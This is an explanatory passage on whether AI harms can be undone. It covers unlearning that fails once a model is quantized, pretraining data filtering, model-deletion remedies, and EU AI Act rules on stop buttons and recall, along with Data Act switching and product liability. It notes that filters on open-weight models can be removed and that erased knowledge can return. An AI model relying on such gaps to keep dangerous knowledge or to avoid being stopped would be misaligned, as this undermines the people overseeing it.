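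Knowledge removed from a model can also come back without anyone trying to recover it. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget before compression and 83 per cent after it. These averages cover unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities, the methods developers would most want to use.

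Leaving material out of the training data works better than trying to remove it from a trained model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats before training. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, more than ten times as many as models treated with the best methods applied after training. But they could still use the information when somebody included it in a prompt. Filtering also requires developers to know in advance what they will later regret including, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. They can guess that instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous, but not that a particular newspaper article about a tenant is false.

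The developer of a hosted model can add a filter that blocks answers about a particular person and can limit who retrains the model. If the weights are open, anyone can remove the filter or compress the file. In both cases, the person has no good way to check what the model retains. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and the European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that an authority could order a developer to delete a whole model if the developer had processed the data unlawfully. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission used this remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete the algorithms it had developed with its users' photos.

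### Rules on stopping, recalling and switching

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising them can disregard or reverse their output, and can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 20, a maker that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall aims to get customers' existing systems returned, taken out of service or disabled.

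Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an unlawful system that poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The company has at most 15 working days to comply. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a maker that refuses.

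The Data Act, another EU law, deals with dependence on a supplier. A cloud customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically impossible. Providers may now charge only what switching costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for switching.

| Rule | What it reaches | In force in October 2026? | Who can invoke it |
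|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system in use, and its output | No | The staff who supervise it |
| AI Act, Article 20 | A high-risk system on the market | No | Its maker |
| AI Act, Article 79 | An AI system that poses a risk | Yes | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model, hosted or open | Yes | The Commission |
| Data Act, switching rules | A cloud service and the customer's data | Yes, since September 2025 | The customer |

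The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 20. This also weakens Article 79 for now, because authorities can't find a company in breach of a duty that does not yet apply. Authorities can still act against practices that the Act already bans.

The European Commission's power over general-purpose AI models works well when the maker hosts the model, because the maker can switch it off. If the model's weights have been published, the Commission could make the publisher take them down, and national authorities could act against companies that build the model into unlawful products. But neither could retrieve a copy already downloaded to someone's laptop.

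The Data Act's switching rules would let the letting agency move its tenants' files and the agent's records to another provider, if the agent runs on a cloud service the Act covers. The rules exclude material protected as the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, which may include a model the provider adapted for the agency. In 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the rules for some custom-made services under older contracts.

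None of these rules lets the tenant stop the agent or reverse what it did. Handling deposits is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duty to provide a stop button would probably not apply to the agency's system even after 2027. Like anyone else, she can complain to the national authority under Article 85 if she thinks someone has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but she can't make it order a recall. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate right to complain to the AI Office about the model's maker.

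Affected people have more direct rights to compensation, which offsets harm without undoing it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and the loss of personal data files without proving that the maker was negligent. A ChatGPT user might have a claim if a defective model made their illness worse. The tenant probably would not, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as the interest on her loan. She would have to rely on Irish law and on the agency's willingness to pay.
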